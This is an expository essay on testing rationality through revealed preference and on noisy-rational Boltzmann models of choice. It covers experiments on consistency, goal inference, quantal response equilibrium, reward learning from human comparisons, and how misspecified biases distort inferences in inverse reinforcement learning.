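Economists have a test of rationality that allows people to want almost anything, as long as their wants are stable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem and Hal Varian's 1982 methods.

Suppose the shopper buys only bread and milk. On Monday a loaf costs £2 and a carton of milk costs £1, and she buys four loaves and one carton. On Tuesday a loaf costs £1 and a carton costs £2, and she buys one loaf and four cartons.

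| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Four loaves, one carton | £9 (bought) | £6 |
| One loaf, four cartons | £6 | £9 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for £6 and spent the other £3 on three more cartons. She chose Monday's basket instead, so she must like it at least as much as one loaf and seven cartons. If more is better, she must like it more than Tuesday's basket of one loaf and four cartons. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday shows that she likes Tuesday's basket more than Monday's. No stable set of wants in which more is better fits both purchases.

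The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Buying one basket directly reveals a preference for it over any other basket that cost no more at the time. A chain of such comparisons reveals a preference indirectly. Under GARP, if someone's purchases reveal a preference for basket A over basket B in either way, then A must have cost at least as much as B when they bought B.

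By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits all of them. A utility function gives each basket a number, and it fits a purchase if the shopper could not have afforded a basket with a higher number than the one she bought. The function must also give larger baskets higher numbers. Otherwise, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any set of purchases.

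A single purchase always satisfies GARP, so the test can't answer the charge of emptiness for single acts. Nor can any series of purchases fail if prices never change. But after Monday's purchase, GARP does rule out some of what the shopper might do on Tuesday. There are five ways to spend exactly £9 on whole loaves and cartons at Tuesday's prices:

- Nine loaves and no milk
- Seven loaves and one carton
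- Five loaves and two cartons
- Three loaves and three cartons
- One loaf and four cartons

GARP forbids the last two. She could have afforded either of them on Monday but chose another basket, which costs only £6 on Tuesday. An observer can predict on Monday evening that she won't choose either, without knowing whether she prefers bread or milk. The test is weak, because someone who picked one of the five baskets at random would pass three times out of five. It becomes harder to pass by luck with more purchases at different prices.

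### Measuring inconsistency

One careless choice among many purchases can violate GARP. Researchers therefore usually report how serious the violations are, using Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they shrink every budget to a fraction *e* of what the person spent, and count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that the smaller budget would have covered. The index is the largest *e* at which no violation remains.

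The shopper spent £9 each day, so her reduced budget is 9*e* pounds. The basket she didn't buy cost £6. If 9*e* is more than 6, she could have bought that basket and had money left over, so the contradiction remains. When 9*e* is exactly 6, nothing is left over, and she may like both baskets equally. The index is therefore 6/9, or 2/3.

An index of 2/3 means she may be wasting up to a third of her money. For example, suppose she values every basket at the lower of its two costs. Both baskets she bought are then worth 6 to her, but for the same £9 she could have bought three loaves and three cartons, which are worth 9. A trader could also profit by buying each basket for £6 on the day it is cheap and selling it to her for £9 on the day she wants it.

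### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts along a line on a graph. The computer drew a new line each round, changing how many points they had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. Only one account in each round would count for payment, and each was equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid each participant a euro for every four points in that round's chosen account.

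The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Choi and colleagues found no violations in 22.8% of participants, and 45.2% scored above 0.95. They compared these results with 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. All of the simulated people violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. Only about 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. The test can therefore tell most people from random choosers, even though most people fail it if it allows no errors.

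Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, repeated this kind of task with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, who each made 22 choices. The average index was 0.941, and 28.2% of customers had no violations. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9. The higher average may partly reflect an easier design, in which each round had 11 options and everyone faced the same set of budgets.

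The customers had also let the chain record what they bought, so Chen and colleagues could calculate a consistency index from two years of each person's spending on meat and vegetables. The average was 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment, but people who scored higher in one setting did not tend to score higher in the other.

A further check suggests that the supermarket scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares across the rounds of the experiment or the months of supermarket data, which broke any connection between their choices and the prices. In the experiment, 77% of people scored higher than at least 95% of their shuffled versions, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Someone who spends about the same share on meat every month will score well even if they never look at prices.

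The missing correlation is harder to reconcile with another result from the Dutch study. After allowing for income, education and other differences, Choi and colleagues found that households had 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation higher the person in charge of their finances scored on consistency. They took the score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. But the score measures individuals imprecisely. When Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, compared scores from two halves of each Dutch participant's choices, the reliability was only 0.503, where 1 would be perfect. They attributed such results mainly to how little people differ in consistency, not to large measurement errors. An observer can expect most people to do better than chance on these tasks, but has much less reason to expect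 a particular person who was consistent last time to be unusually consistent next time.

Violations also probably have different causes in the two settings. The experiment is short and participants know the odds, so their wants have little time to change and a contradiction is probably a mistake. Over two years of shopping, people may want more stew in winter or buy more meat when guests are staying. Choi and colleagues pointed out that someone whose wants depend on something the researcher hasn't recorded may fail the test without making any mistake. The researcher could include the season when describing each basket, but nobody can fail the test if every month counts as different from every other.

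### Consistent but not sensible

Someone can pass the test and still choose badly. A participant who always put every point in the left-hand account would get a perfect score, because caring only about that account is a consistent preference. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, yet this person would often put everything in the one where points were more expensive. In the Dutch study, 29 people almost always chose the same end of the line.

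Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming that participants care only about how much they might win and with what probability. A single choice can then count against someone's rationality. Suppose the bread and milk are two accounts, each with a 50% chance of paying out, and a person chooses four points in the expensive one and one in the cheap one. For the same cost, they could have had one point in the expensive account and seven in the cheap one. An equal chance of one point or seven is better than an equal chance of one or four. When Choi and colleagues added this requirement, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

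*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of rationality in an experiment with three accounts and 50 rounds. The weakest version required only a stable utility function, and 63.1% of participants scored above 0.95 on it. That share fell to 28.0% when participants also had to avoid any gamble that was clearly worse than another they could afford. It fell to 16.1% when they had to maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The weakest version was the only one that any participants satisfied perfectly, and 16.1% did so.

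With three accounts, people's choices can form a circle like Maurice's without any two choices directly contradicting each other. Dembo and colleagues found that every inconsistent participant also had at least one pair of choices that did contradict each other directly, like the shopper's two baskets.

Language models can also be very consistent without having the same wants in every setting. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, had an average index above 0.997 on budgets for risk, time, sharing and food, but that language models satisfied GARP much less well when researchers gave them roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content from insensitivity to economically unimportant features. Broome's question arises here too, because someone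 has to decide which features are unimportant. If an investment's position on a list counts as a real difference, a model that always picks the first one is perfectly consistent.

### Which versions can fail?

How much evidence it takes to refute the rationality assumption depends on how much the observer has fixed beforehand.

| What the observer assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some beliefs and desires make the act sensible | Nothing |
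| The agent has stable wants in which more is better | Two or more purchases at different prices |
| The agent also cares only about the size and probability of winnings | One choice of a clearly worse gamble |
| The agent has particular beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them | One failed prediction |

Ordinary intentional prediction belongs in the last row, where a single act can refute it. But an observer can't tell from a failed prediction alone which part of the assumption was wrong. When the shopper takes the bus to the seaside, the observer may have been mistaken about what she believed, what she wanted, or whether she would act sensibly. Dennett advised observers to doubt an agent's rationality last. An observer who follows this advice may decide that the shopper loves the beach, but should then expect her to go back on her next free afternoon and to be pleased if someone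 offers her a lift.

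## How does a noisy-rational model predict choices and infer goals?

A noisy-rational model predicts only that an agent will choose better options more often than worse ones, so a single failed prediction doesn't refute it. The shopper's trip to the seaside is weak evidence against the model. Going there on most of the days when groceries mattered more to her would be strong evidence. An observer using the model has to specify both what the agent wants and how often it will make errors.

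### The formula

In the standard version, which researchers call Boltzmann-rational after a formula in physics, the probability of an act is proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(act) = exp(β × value of the act) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available acts

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose an agent has two options, worth 2 and 0. At β = 1, their weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so the agent chooses the better option with probability 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88.

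| β | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.998 |

With two options, only the difference in value matters, so options worth 12 and 10 give the same choice probabilities as options worth 2 and 0. Mistakes that lose little value are more common than mistakes that lose a lot. At β = 1, an agent picks the better option 55% of the time when it is worth 0.2 more, and 99% of the time when it is worth 5 more.

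The formula is a planner with one adjustable number, β. For the woman choosing between walking to work and taking the bus, walking was better by 0.6 on dry days and worse by 0.5 on wet ones. If her β is 5, she will walk on 95% of dry days and take the bus on 92% of wet ones. In a sequence of choices, as in chess, the value of each act includes what the agent can expect to gain afterwards.

### Running the formula backwards

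An observer who knows what someone wants can use the formula to predict what they will do. The formula and Bayes' rule together also let an observer infer what someone wants from the steps they took, which is called inverse planning. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the observed steps is proportional to the goal's prior probability multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would take those steps.

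For example, a woman leaves her office, and at every junction one turn leads toward the station and the other toward the park. The turn toward her goal is worth 2 to her and the other turn 0. The observer assumes that β is 1 and at first thinks the two goals equally likely. After one turn toward the station, the probability that she is going there is 88%. After two, it is 98%, and the probability that her next turn will also be toward the station is 87%. If she turns toward the park instead, the probability that she is going to the station falls back to 88%.

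Background knowledge changes these numbers. If nine in ten people who leave this office go to the park, one turn toward the station raises the probability that the walker is going there from 10% to only 45%, and a second turn raises it to 86%. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 needs two turns to become as confident as one turn would make them at β = 1. An observer who assumed ideal rationality would be certain after one turn, but could not explain a walker who turned first toward the station and then toward the park, because an ideally rational walker would not make both turns for either goal.

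### Do people infer goals this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgements about goals match these calculations. They had introduced the approach in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) as a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance.

In the first of their three experiments, 16 participants watched a small circle, described as an alien, move across a grid with a wall and three marked goals. The animation paused along the way, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some versions the wall had a gap. If the alien walked around the wall when it could have taken a shorter route through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall.

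In the second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the path before judging what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw one or more complete paths and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule based only on the alien's last step. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

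| What the model allows | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the last step fitted the same goal as the whole route. But when the alien had gone around a wall with a gap and its latest steps fitted two goals equally well, participants rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other because of the earlier detour, while under the simple rule the two were about equally likely.

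The third experiment is relevant to the charge that the rationality assumption is empty. An observer can explain any path by assuming enough intermediate stops, just as the seaside story explained the shopper's bus ride. But under Bayes' rule, a goal with an extra stop starts out less probable, so it becomes the better explanation only if it accounts for enough steps that would otherwise be wasteful. Participants' judgements fitted this pattern. They were most confident that an alien had a stop to make when it took large detours through the same square from different starting points.

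The best-fitting value of β depended on which goals the model allowed. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2.0 for the model in which the goal could change. Both models were fitted to judgements of the same paths, but the fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as noise. A low β may therefore result from the observer leaving out some of the agent's goals rather than from the agent being careless.

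These experiments are good evidence about how people interpret behaviour in simple mazes, but they don't test whether real agents choose as the formula predicts, because the experimenters drew the aliens' paths themselves.

### Three reasons for using this formula

Many other formulas would also make better options more likely. Researchers have given three main arguments for this one.

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that an agent misjudges the value of each option by a random amount, then picks the option that seems best. The economist Daniel McFadden showed that this produces the formula if the errors are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter on the version economists use, relates the size of the errors to β. Their standard deviation is about 1.28 at β = 1 and about 0.43 at β = 3.

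Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the random amounts could stand for the agent's errors or for things the agent cares about that the researcher left out. A woman who takes the bus on a dry day may have misjudged the walk, or she may have a blister. The formula gives the same probability either way, but she has made no mistake if she has a blister.

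Another argument for the Boltzmann formula starts from the observer's ignorance. Suppose a driver can take routes with zero, one or two left turns, and the observer knows only that the driver averages half a left turn per trip. The driver might split trips equally between the routes with zero and one, or might take the route with zero three times out of four and the route with two otherwise. Many other patterns also fit. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the pattern that spreads the probabilities as evenly as the known average allows. Here that gives 62%, 27% and 12% for zero, one and two left turns, so each extra left turn divides the probability by about 2.3. This is the Boltzmann formula with a cost of 0.83 per left turn and β = 1.

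Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They used a fifth of the usable trips to learn how much the drivers seemed to dislike different kinds of road and turn, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% when predicting that drivers would take the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. Unlike the alien experiments, this is evidence that a noisy-rational model can predict what people actually do.

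Allowing for noise also prevents indifference from explaining every choice. If a driver doesn't care which roads they take, every route is optimal, so an observer who assumes ideal rationality can explain any trip as indifference. Under the noisy-rational model, an indifferent driver chooses among the routes at random, so regular habits are evidence against indifference.

### A cost of deliberation

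The remaining argument treats imperfect choice as a sensible response to the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that starts with default probabilities for its options, p₀, and changes them to new ones, p, by deliberating. They assume that less probable outcomes cost more to bring about and that the costs of successive steps add up. These assumptions lead to a cost based on the logarithm of probability. The agent chooses p to make the following quantity as large as possible, where U(x) is the value of option x:

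Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second is the divergence of p from p₀, which is zero if the agent keeps its default probabilities and grows as the agent moves away from them. A high β makes the penalty for deliberation small.

At the best p, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. The marginal gain must therefore be the same number, c, for every option:

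U(x) − (1/β)(log[p(x)/p₀(x)] + 1) = c

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent has no default preference among the options, p₀ is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the usual formula.

For the options worth 2 and 0, with equal defaults and β = 1, choosing at random earns 1 on average and requires no deliberation. Always choosing the better option earns 2, but deliberation subtracts 0.69, leaving 1.31. Choosing it 88% of the time earns 1.76, and deliberation subtracts only 0.33, leaving 1.43, which is the best the agent can do.

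This version predicts that people who are too busy to think (β near zero) will follow their habits instead of choosing at random. Suppose someone's default is to take the better option 10% of the time. Deliberation raises this to only 45% at β = 1, but to 98% at β = 3.

Taken literally, the argument requires the agent to find the best amount of deliberation, which is a harder problem than the original choice. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent doesn't have to solve this problem, because it can consider options at random until it runs out of time and then take the best one it has found. The observer can describe the agent's choices with a formula in which β plays much the same role as the number of options considered.

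### What choices leave undetermined

Value and β appear in the formula only as a product, so choices alone can't separate them. If someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time, that option may be worth 2 more to them with a β of 1, or 4 more with a β of 0.5. A careful shopper who slightly prefers brown bread and a careless one who loves it can make the same choices. Researchers who use the formula usually deal with this by fixing the scale, β, at 1, as Bierlaire does in *Logit with multiple alternatives*.

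This doesn't affect predictions as long as the person's wants and their care in choosing stay the same. It does matter if the observer wants to know how much the bread is worth to the shopper, or what she would do with more time to choose.

### The second bus

The formula also goes wrong when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter values going by car and going by bus equally, so the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. All three options have the same value, so the formula now gives each a probability of 1/3. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

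The cause is a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The car and the first bus were equally likely before the second bus arrived, so the formula keeps them equally likely. The noisy-rational model obeys this rule, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states, but people often don't. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) wrongly lists the rule among those the model violates.

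The formula fails here because its derivation from random errors requires those errors to be independent, and someone who overestimates how long one bus takes will overestimate the other by the same amount. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes a common remedy, which is to treat the choice as first between car and bus and then between the two buses. The more alike the buses are, the less the second one adds to the value of going by bus, and the closer the car's share gets back to 1/2. In Ortega and Braun's version, the observer could instead give the car a default probability of 1/2 and each bus 1/4.

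Both remedies require deciding which options count as different, as Broome's problem about Maurice did. Ziebart and colleagues considered a similar case with three equally good routes, two of which begin along the same road. If the driver applies the formula at each junction, the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If the driver applies it to whole routes, each gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues preferred the second result because equally good routes should be equally likely. That seems right if the two routes that share a road soon separate, but if they differ only in which side of a roundabout they use, they are closer to a single option, like the two buses.

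### When other people are choosing too

In a game, the value of an act depends on what other players do. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the noisy-rational model to games in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily, based on values that account for the noise in everyone else's choices.

Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins £4 if both show heads and £1 if both show tails, while Bob wins £1 if they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, Ann shows heads half the time and Bob a fifth of the time. Ann doesn't favour heads, despite the £4 prize, because Bob would then always show tails. In a quantal response equilibrium with β = 1 and payoffs in pounds, Ann shows heads 72% of the time and Bob 39%. Ann now favours heads, but Bob doesn't always show tails because his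 choices are noisy too.

Models of this kind have often fitted experimental games much better than Nash equilibrium. Haile and colleagues proved that this better fit may be no evidence for the models. If researchers can choose the distribution of the errors freely, they can fit any pattern of behaviour in a single game, provided that every act has some chance of occurring. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across acts, or if they may depend on one another but must have the same distribution for every act.

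The result also holds for a single person's choices. Suppose someone has options worth 2 and 0 and picks the worse one nine times out of ten. The observer can suppose that this person values the worse option correctly but overestimates the better one by 27 a tenth of the time and underestimates it by 3 the rest of the time, so the errors average zero. The better option then seems to be worth 29 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise, so the person always picks the option that seems better and still gets it wrong 90% of the time. The observer has chosen the errors to fit the behaviour, as the observer in the earlier proof chose the reward function to fit it.

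The usual formula avoids this by giving every option independent errors with the same distribution, but it may still rule out very little. With two options and a β estimated from the same choices, it fits any result in which the person picks the better option at least half the time. It rules out more with three options of known value. If they are worth 2, 1 and 0, the formula predicts the same ratio between choices of the first and second as between choices of the second and third.

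### Restrictions that give the model content

Researchers can also test noisy rationality without assuming the exact formula. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed restricting the choice probabilities directly. Players must choose better acts more often than worse ones, and must choose an act more often if its expected value rises while the others' stay the same. The person who picks the worse option nine times out of ten fails the first requirement.

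Haile and colleagues recommended comparing behaviour across games. If the errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change, acts whose relative value has risen must become more common in ways that researchers can check. Another test is to remove an option. If the errors and values of the remaining options stay the same, none of them can become less likely to be chosen. This test doesn't require independent errors, so the errors for the two buses can be correlated.

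Many researchers had estimated a new β for every version of a game, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. Haile and colleagues cite a case in which a single error distribution successfully predicted choices across versions of one game, but also studies in which a fixed distribution did poorly. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used games similar to Ann and Bob's and did not assume a particular error distribution. The test rejected quantal response equilibrium for the participants as a group, but when each participant was tested separately, more than half showed choices consistent with the model. The model is harder to reject for one person, however, because there is less data.

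### Learning from human comparisons

AI researchers use noisy-rational models mostly to learn what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe them as the most common models of imperfect choice in machine learning and AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. In the game Wikispeedia, players try to reach a particular article by following links through Wikipedia. Cundy and Filan used a noisy-rational model to infer which article players were trying to reach. Their inferences became considerably more accurate when the model allowed for players who choose a familiar sequence of moves as a single option.

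A more widespread use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward function that makes the people's choices probable under the formula. They then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and answer C to answer B 88% of the time. With β fixed at 1, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and C's is 2 higher. The developers can then predict that people will prefer C to A 73% of the time, even though nobody has compared C with A.

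The formula may mispredict a particular person's choices if it is fitted to comparisons from people with different tastes. Suppose six in ten people always prefer short answers and four in ten always prefer long ones. Fitting the formula to all their comparisons together makes a short answer worth 0.41 more than a long one, as if everyone slightly preferred short answers and often made mistakes. This correctly predicts how often a randomly chosen person will prefer the short answer, but each person's choices are perfectly consistent, and an observer who had seen a few could predict the rest.

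## What happens when the errors are not random?

Suppose a woman wants to quit smoking but smokes on nine days out of ten. A noisy-rational observer, who treats every departure from what people want as a random slip, will conclude that she prefers smoking, with β times the difference in value equal to ln 9, or about 2.2. More data will make the observer more certain. If she smokes on nine of the first ten days, her behaviour is already about 43 million times more likely under a preference for smoking of this size than under an equally strong preference for abstaining.

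The observer will still predict her smoking very well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a similar smoker to show that a model can predict someone's choices without identifying what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans made the more general point that a model can predict observations accurately and still lead to wrong conclusions about things we can't observe. The mistake matters to anyone who wants to help the smoker, since a friend who relied on the observer's conclusion might give her cigarettes as a gift.

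### A model with present bias

People with present bias give extra weight to whatever comes soonest. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a future reward by 1 + k × the delay. If k is 1 per day, someone will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 3 immediately and causes her harm worth 5 the next day. With k = 1, the cigarette's value to her depends on when she considers it.

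| When she considers it | Pleasure | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before smoking | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| The day before | 1.5 | −1.67 | −0.17 |
| With no discounting | 3 | −5 | −2 |

If β is 4.4, she will smoke on 90% of days, as the noisy-rational observer expects. But if someone offers, a day in advance, to lock her cigarettes away, she will accept about two-thirds of the time. The noisy-rational observer, who thinks she prefers smoking, would expect her to accept only 10% of the time.

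Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for present bias and applied it to a fictional person choosing where to have lunch. On two days out of three, the person ended up at a doughnut shop. On the other day, the person walked to a vegetarian café by a longer route that avoided a street with a doughnut shop on it. A model without present bias implies that the person prefers doughnuts and can explain the longer walk only as noise. The model with present bias gave a probability of 59% that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this shows only that people were about evenly divided, but they clearly didn't just count the visits.

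An observer who knows the bias can't always infer the preference. A cigarette that gave the smoker pleasure worth 0.5 and did no harm would also be worth 0.5 to her just before smoking, so she would smoke just as often but have no reason to quit. Her response to the offer of a lock would help distinguish the two cases, but only if the observer can assume that she doesn't enjoy or resent the locking itself.

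Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that this problem is very general. Exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same proportion for each extra day of delay, is the only kind that never makes people reverse their plans just because time has passed. If an agent discounts in another way, several reward functions can fit its behavior even if the observer knows the exact discounting rule and has unlimited data. In almost any environment, some of these reward functions would make different actions best if the agent discounted exponentially.

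The observer also has to know what the agent expects of its future self, because agents with the same wants and the same discounting can differ in this and behave differently as a result. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the later benefits are worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth only −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home. If the agent doesn't foresee this, it will buy a membership and never use it. If it does, it won't join unless it can make itself stick to the original plan.

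Assuming a bias that isn't there can be as misleading as ignoring a real one. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated a learner that updated its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, then fitted its choices with a common psychological model that allows people to learn at different rates from good and bad news. The fitted model made the learner appear to give too much weight to good news and to evidence for what it already believed, the same biases that psychologists often find in people. Similarly, an observer who expects present bias could wrongly conclude that a smoker wants to quit.

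### When a bias makes wants easier to infer

Errors would seem to make an agent's wants harder to infer, but sometimes they make it easier. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated agents, because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases or look up the person's true reward function to check an answer. Each agent had one of these faults, at various strengths:

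- Random noise, as in the Boltzmann model
- Misjudging how far it controls random events
- Optimism or pessimism about outcomes
- Weighing losses and gains unequally, and being less sensitive to differences between large amounts
- Caring about the most intense moment of an experience instead of the total
- Short-sightedness, either by discounting the future too steeply or by ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps
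- Hyperbolic discounting

The agents acted in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, a five-by-five grid, and a driving simulator. At first the observer knew exactly which fault the agent had and how strong it was. After 30 observed steps in the random problems, every fault except the unequal weighing of losses and gains had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational agent. At other strengths, particularly extreme ones, the observer often learned less.

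A rational agent may do the same thing for many different reward functions. Someone who always picks the better of two drinks will pick tea whether it is slightly better or much better. If the person's choices are noisy and the observer knows β, the observer can infer how much more the person values tea from how often they choose it.

Short-sightedness can also help the observer, as the grid shows. The agent crosses ice, slipping sideways on a fifth of its moves, and loses 10 if it falls into a hole. A large reward is worth 4, and a smaller one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational agent goes around the hole to the large reward in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the smaller one. An agent that looks only five moves ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so the observer can infer its value from the path.

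In the driving simulator, the observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. The table shows the typical probability the observer gave to the correct function, converted from Chan and colleagues' scores.

| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four possibilities, the observer would have guessed 25% without watching. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of what they wanted. Those who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they overtook by driving off the road.

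These benefits depend on knowing about the bias. In another version of the grid, an agent that looks at most four moves ahead can't see the reward at the top, so it goes to the one at the bottom. The top reward may be far better, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will conclude that it can't be much better, since an agent that could see a much better reward would have gone to it.

In the random problems and the driving simulator, observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise often gave the true reward function a lower probability than they had before seeing any behaviour, so they would have done better to ignore what the agent did. This loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases that the observer modelled correctly.

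An approximate model of the bias was often enough. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise, as did observers who confused the two kinds of short-sightedness. But each simulated agent had only one fault, whereas a real smoker may be short-sighted, optimistic about her health and badly informed at once. The observer also chose from a list that contained the agent's fault or something close to it.

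### Which mistakes are harmless?

No model of a person is perfect, so it would help to know which errors still let an observer correctly infer what the person wants. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for observers with unlimited data, using two standards of success. Under the weaker standard, the inferred reward function must have exactly the same best policies as the true one. Under the stricter standard, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true one. A model of the agent is robust to a particular mistake if an observer who makes that mistake is still guaranteed to meet the chosen standard.

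| What the observer assumes | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always chooses optimally | Robust to no mistakes | No guarantee even without a mistake |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | Robust if the agent's most common act in every situation is really the best, and it sometimes takes every other act | Robust only to a wrong β |

An observer who assumes optimal behaviour is easily misled. If two routes to work are equally good but a driver always takes the same one out of habit, the observer will wrongly conclude that the other is worse. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can still identify the best act despite larger errors. If someone chooses options worth 2, 1 and 0 respectively 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, the observer will correctly infer that the first is best but will reverse the order of the other two. In the smoker's case, the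 observer will get even the best act wrong, because the act she chooses most often is not the best by her own standards.

A wrong β does no harm only if the agent has the same β in every situation. In that case, the error only rescales the inferred values, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. But if someone chooses a car carefully and lunch carelessly, assuming a single β will make them seem to care less about lunch than they do.

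Varying β can also correct for bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a single β treats all errors in human feedback as uniform noise. It proposes lowering β for comparisons where people are likely to be biased, so that those comparisons count for less. This would keep an observer from inferring too much from the smoker's daily choices, but it wouldn't reveal what she wants.

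### Small mistakes with large effects

None of the standard models is robust, by either criterion, to a wrong discount rate or to a mistake about the consequences of the agent's actions. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results. Their next paper showed that this is not guaranteed.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. For the standard models, even a tiny mistake about the discount rate or about how the environment works can lead to an error of about 0.5.

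For example, suppose a woman values next year's rewards at 90% of this year's, but the observer assumes 91%. Taking a course gives her a reward of −89.5 this year and 100 next year, so she prefers taking it by 90 − 89.5 = 0.5. The observer can see the size of this preference from her choices, but not the two rewards. Rewards of −90.5 and 100 would fit the assumed rate, because 91 − 90.5 is also 0.5. But with those rewards and her real rate, the course would be worth −0.5. An observer who later learned the correct rate but kept the inferred rewards would advise her not to take it.

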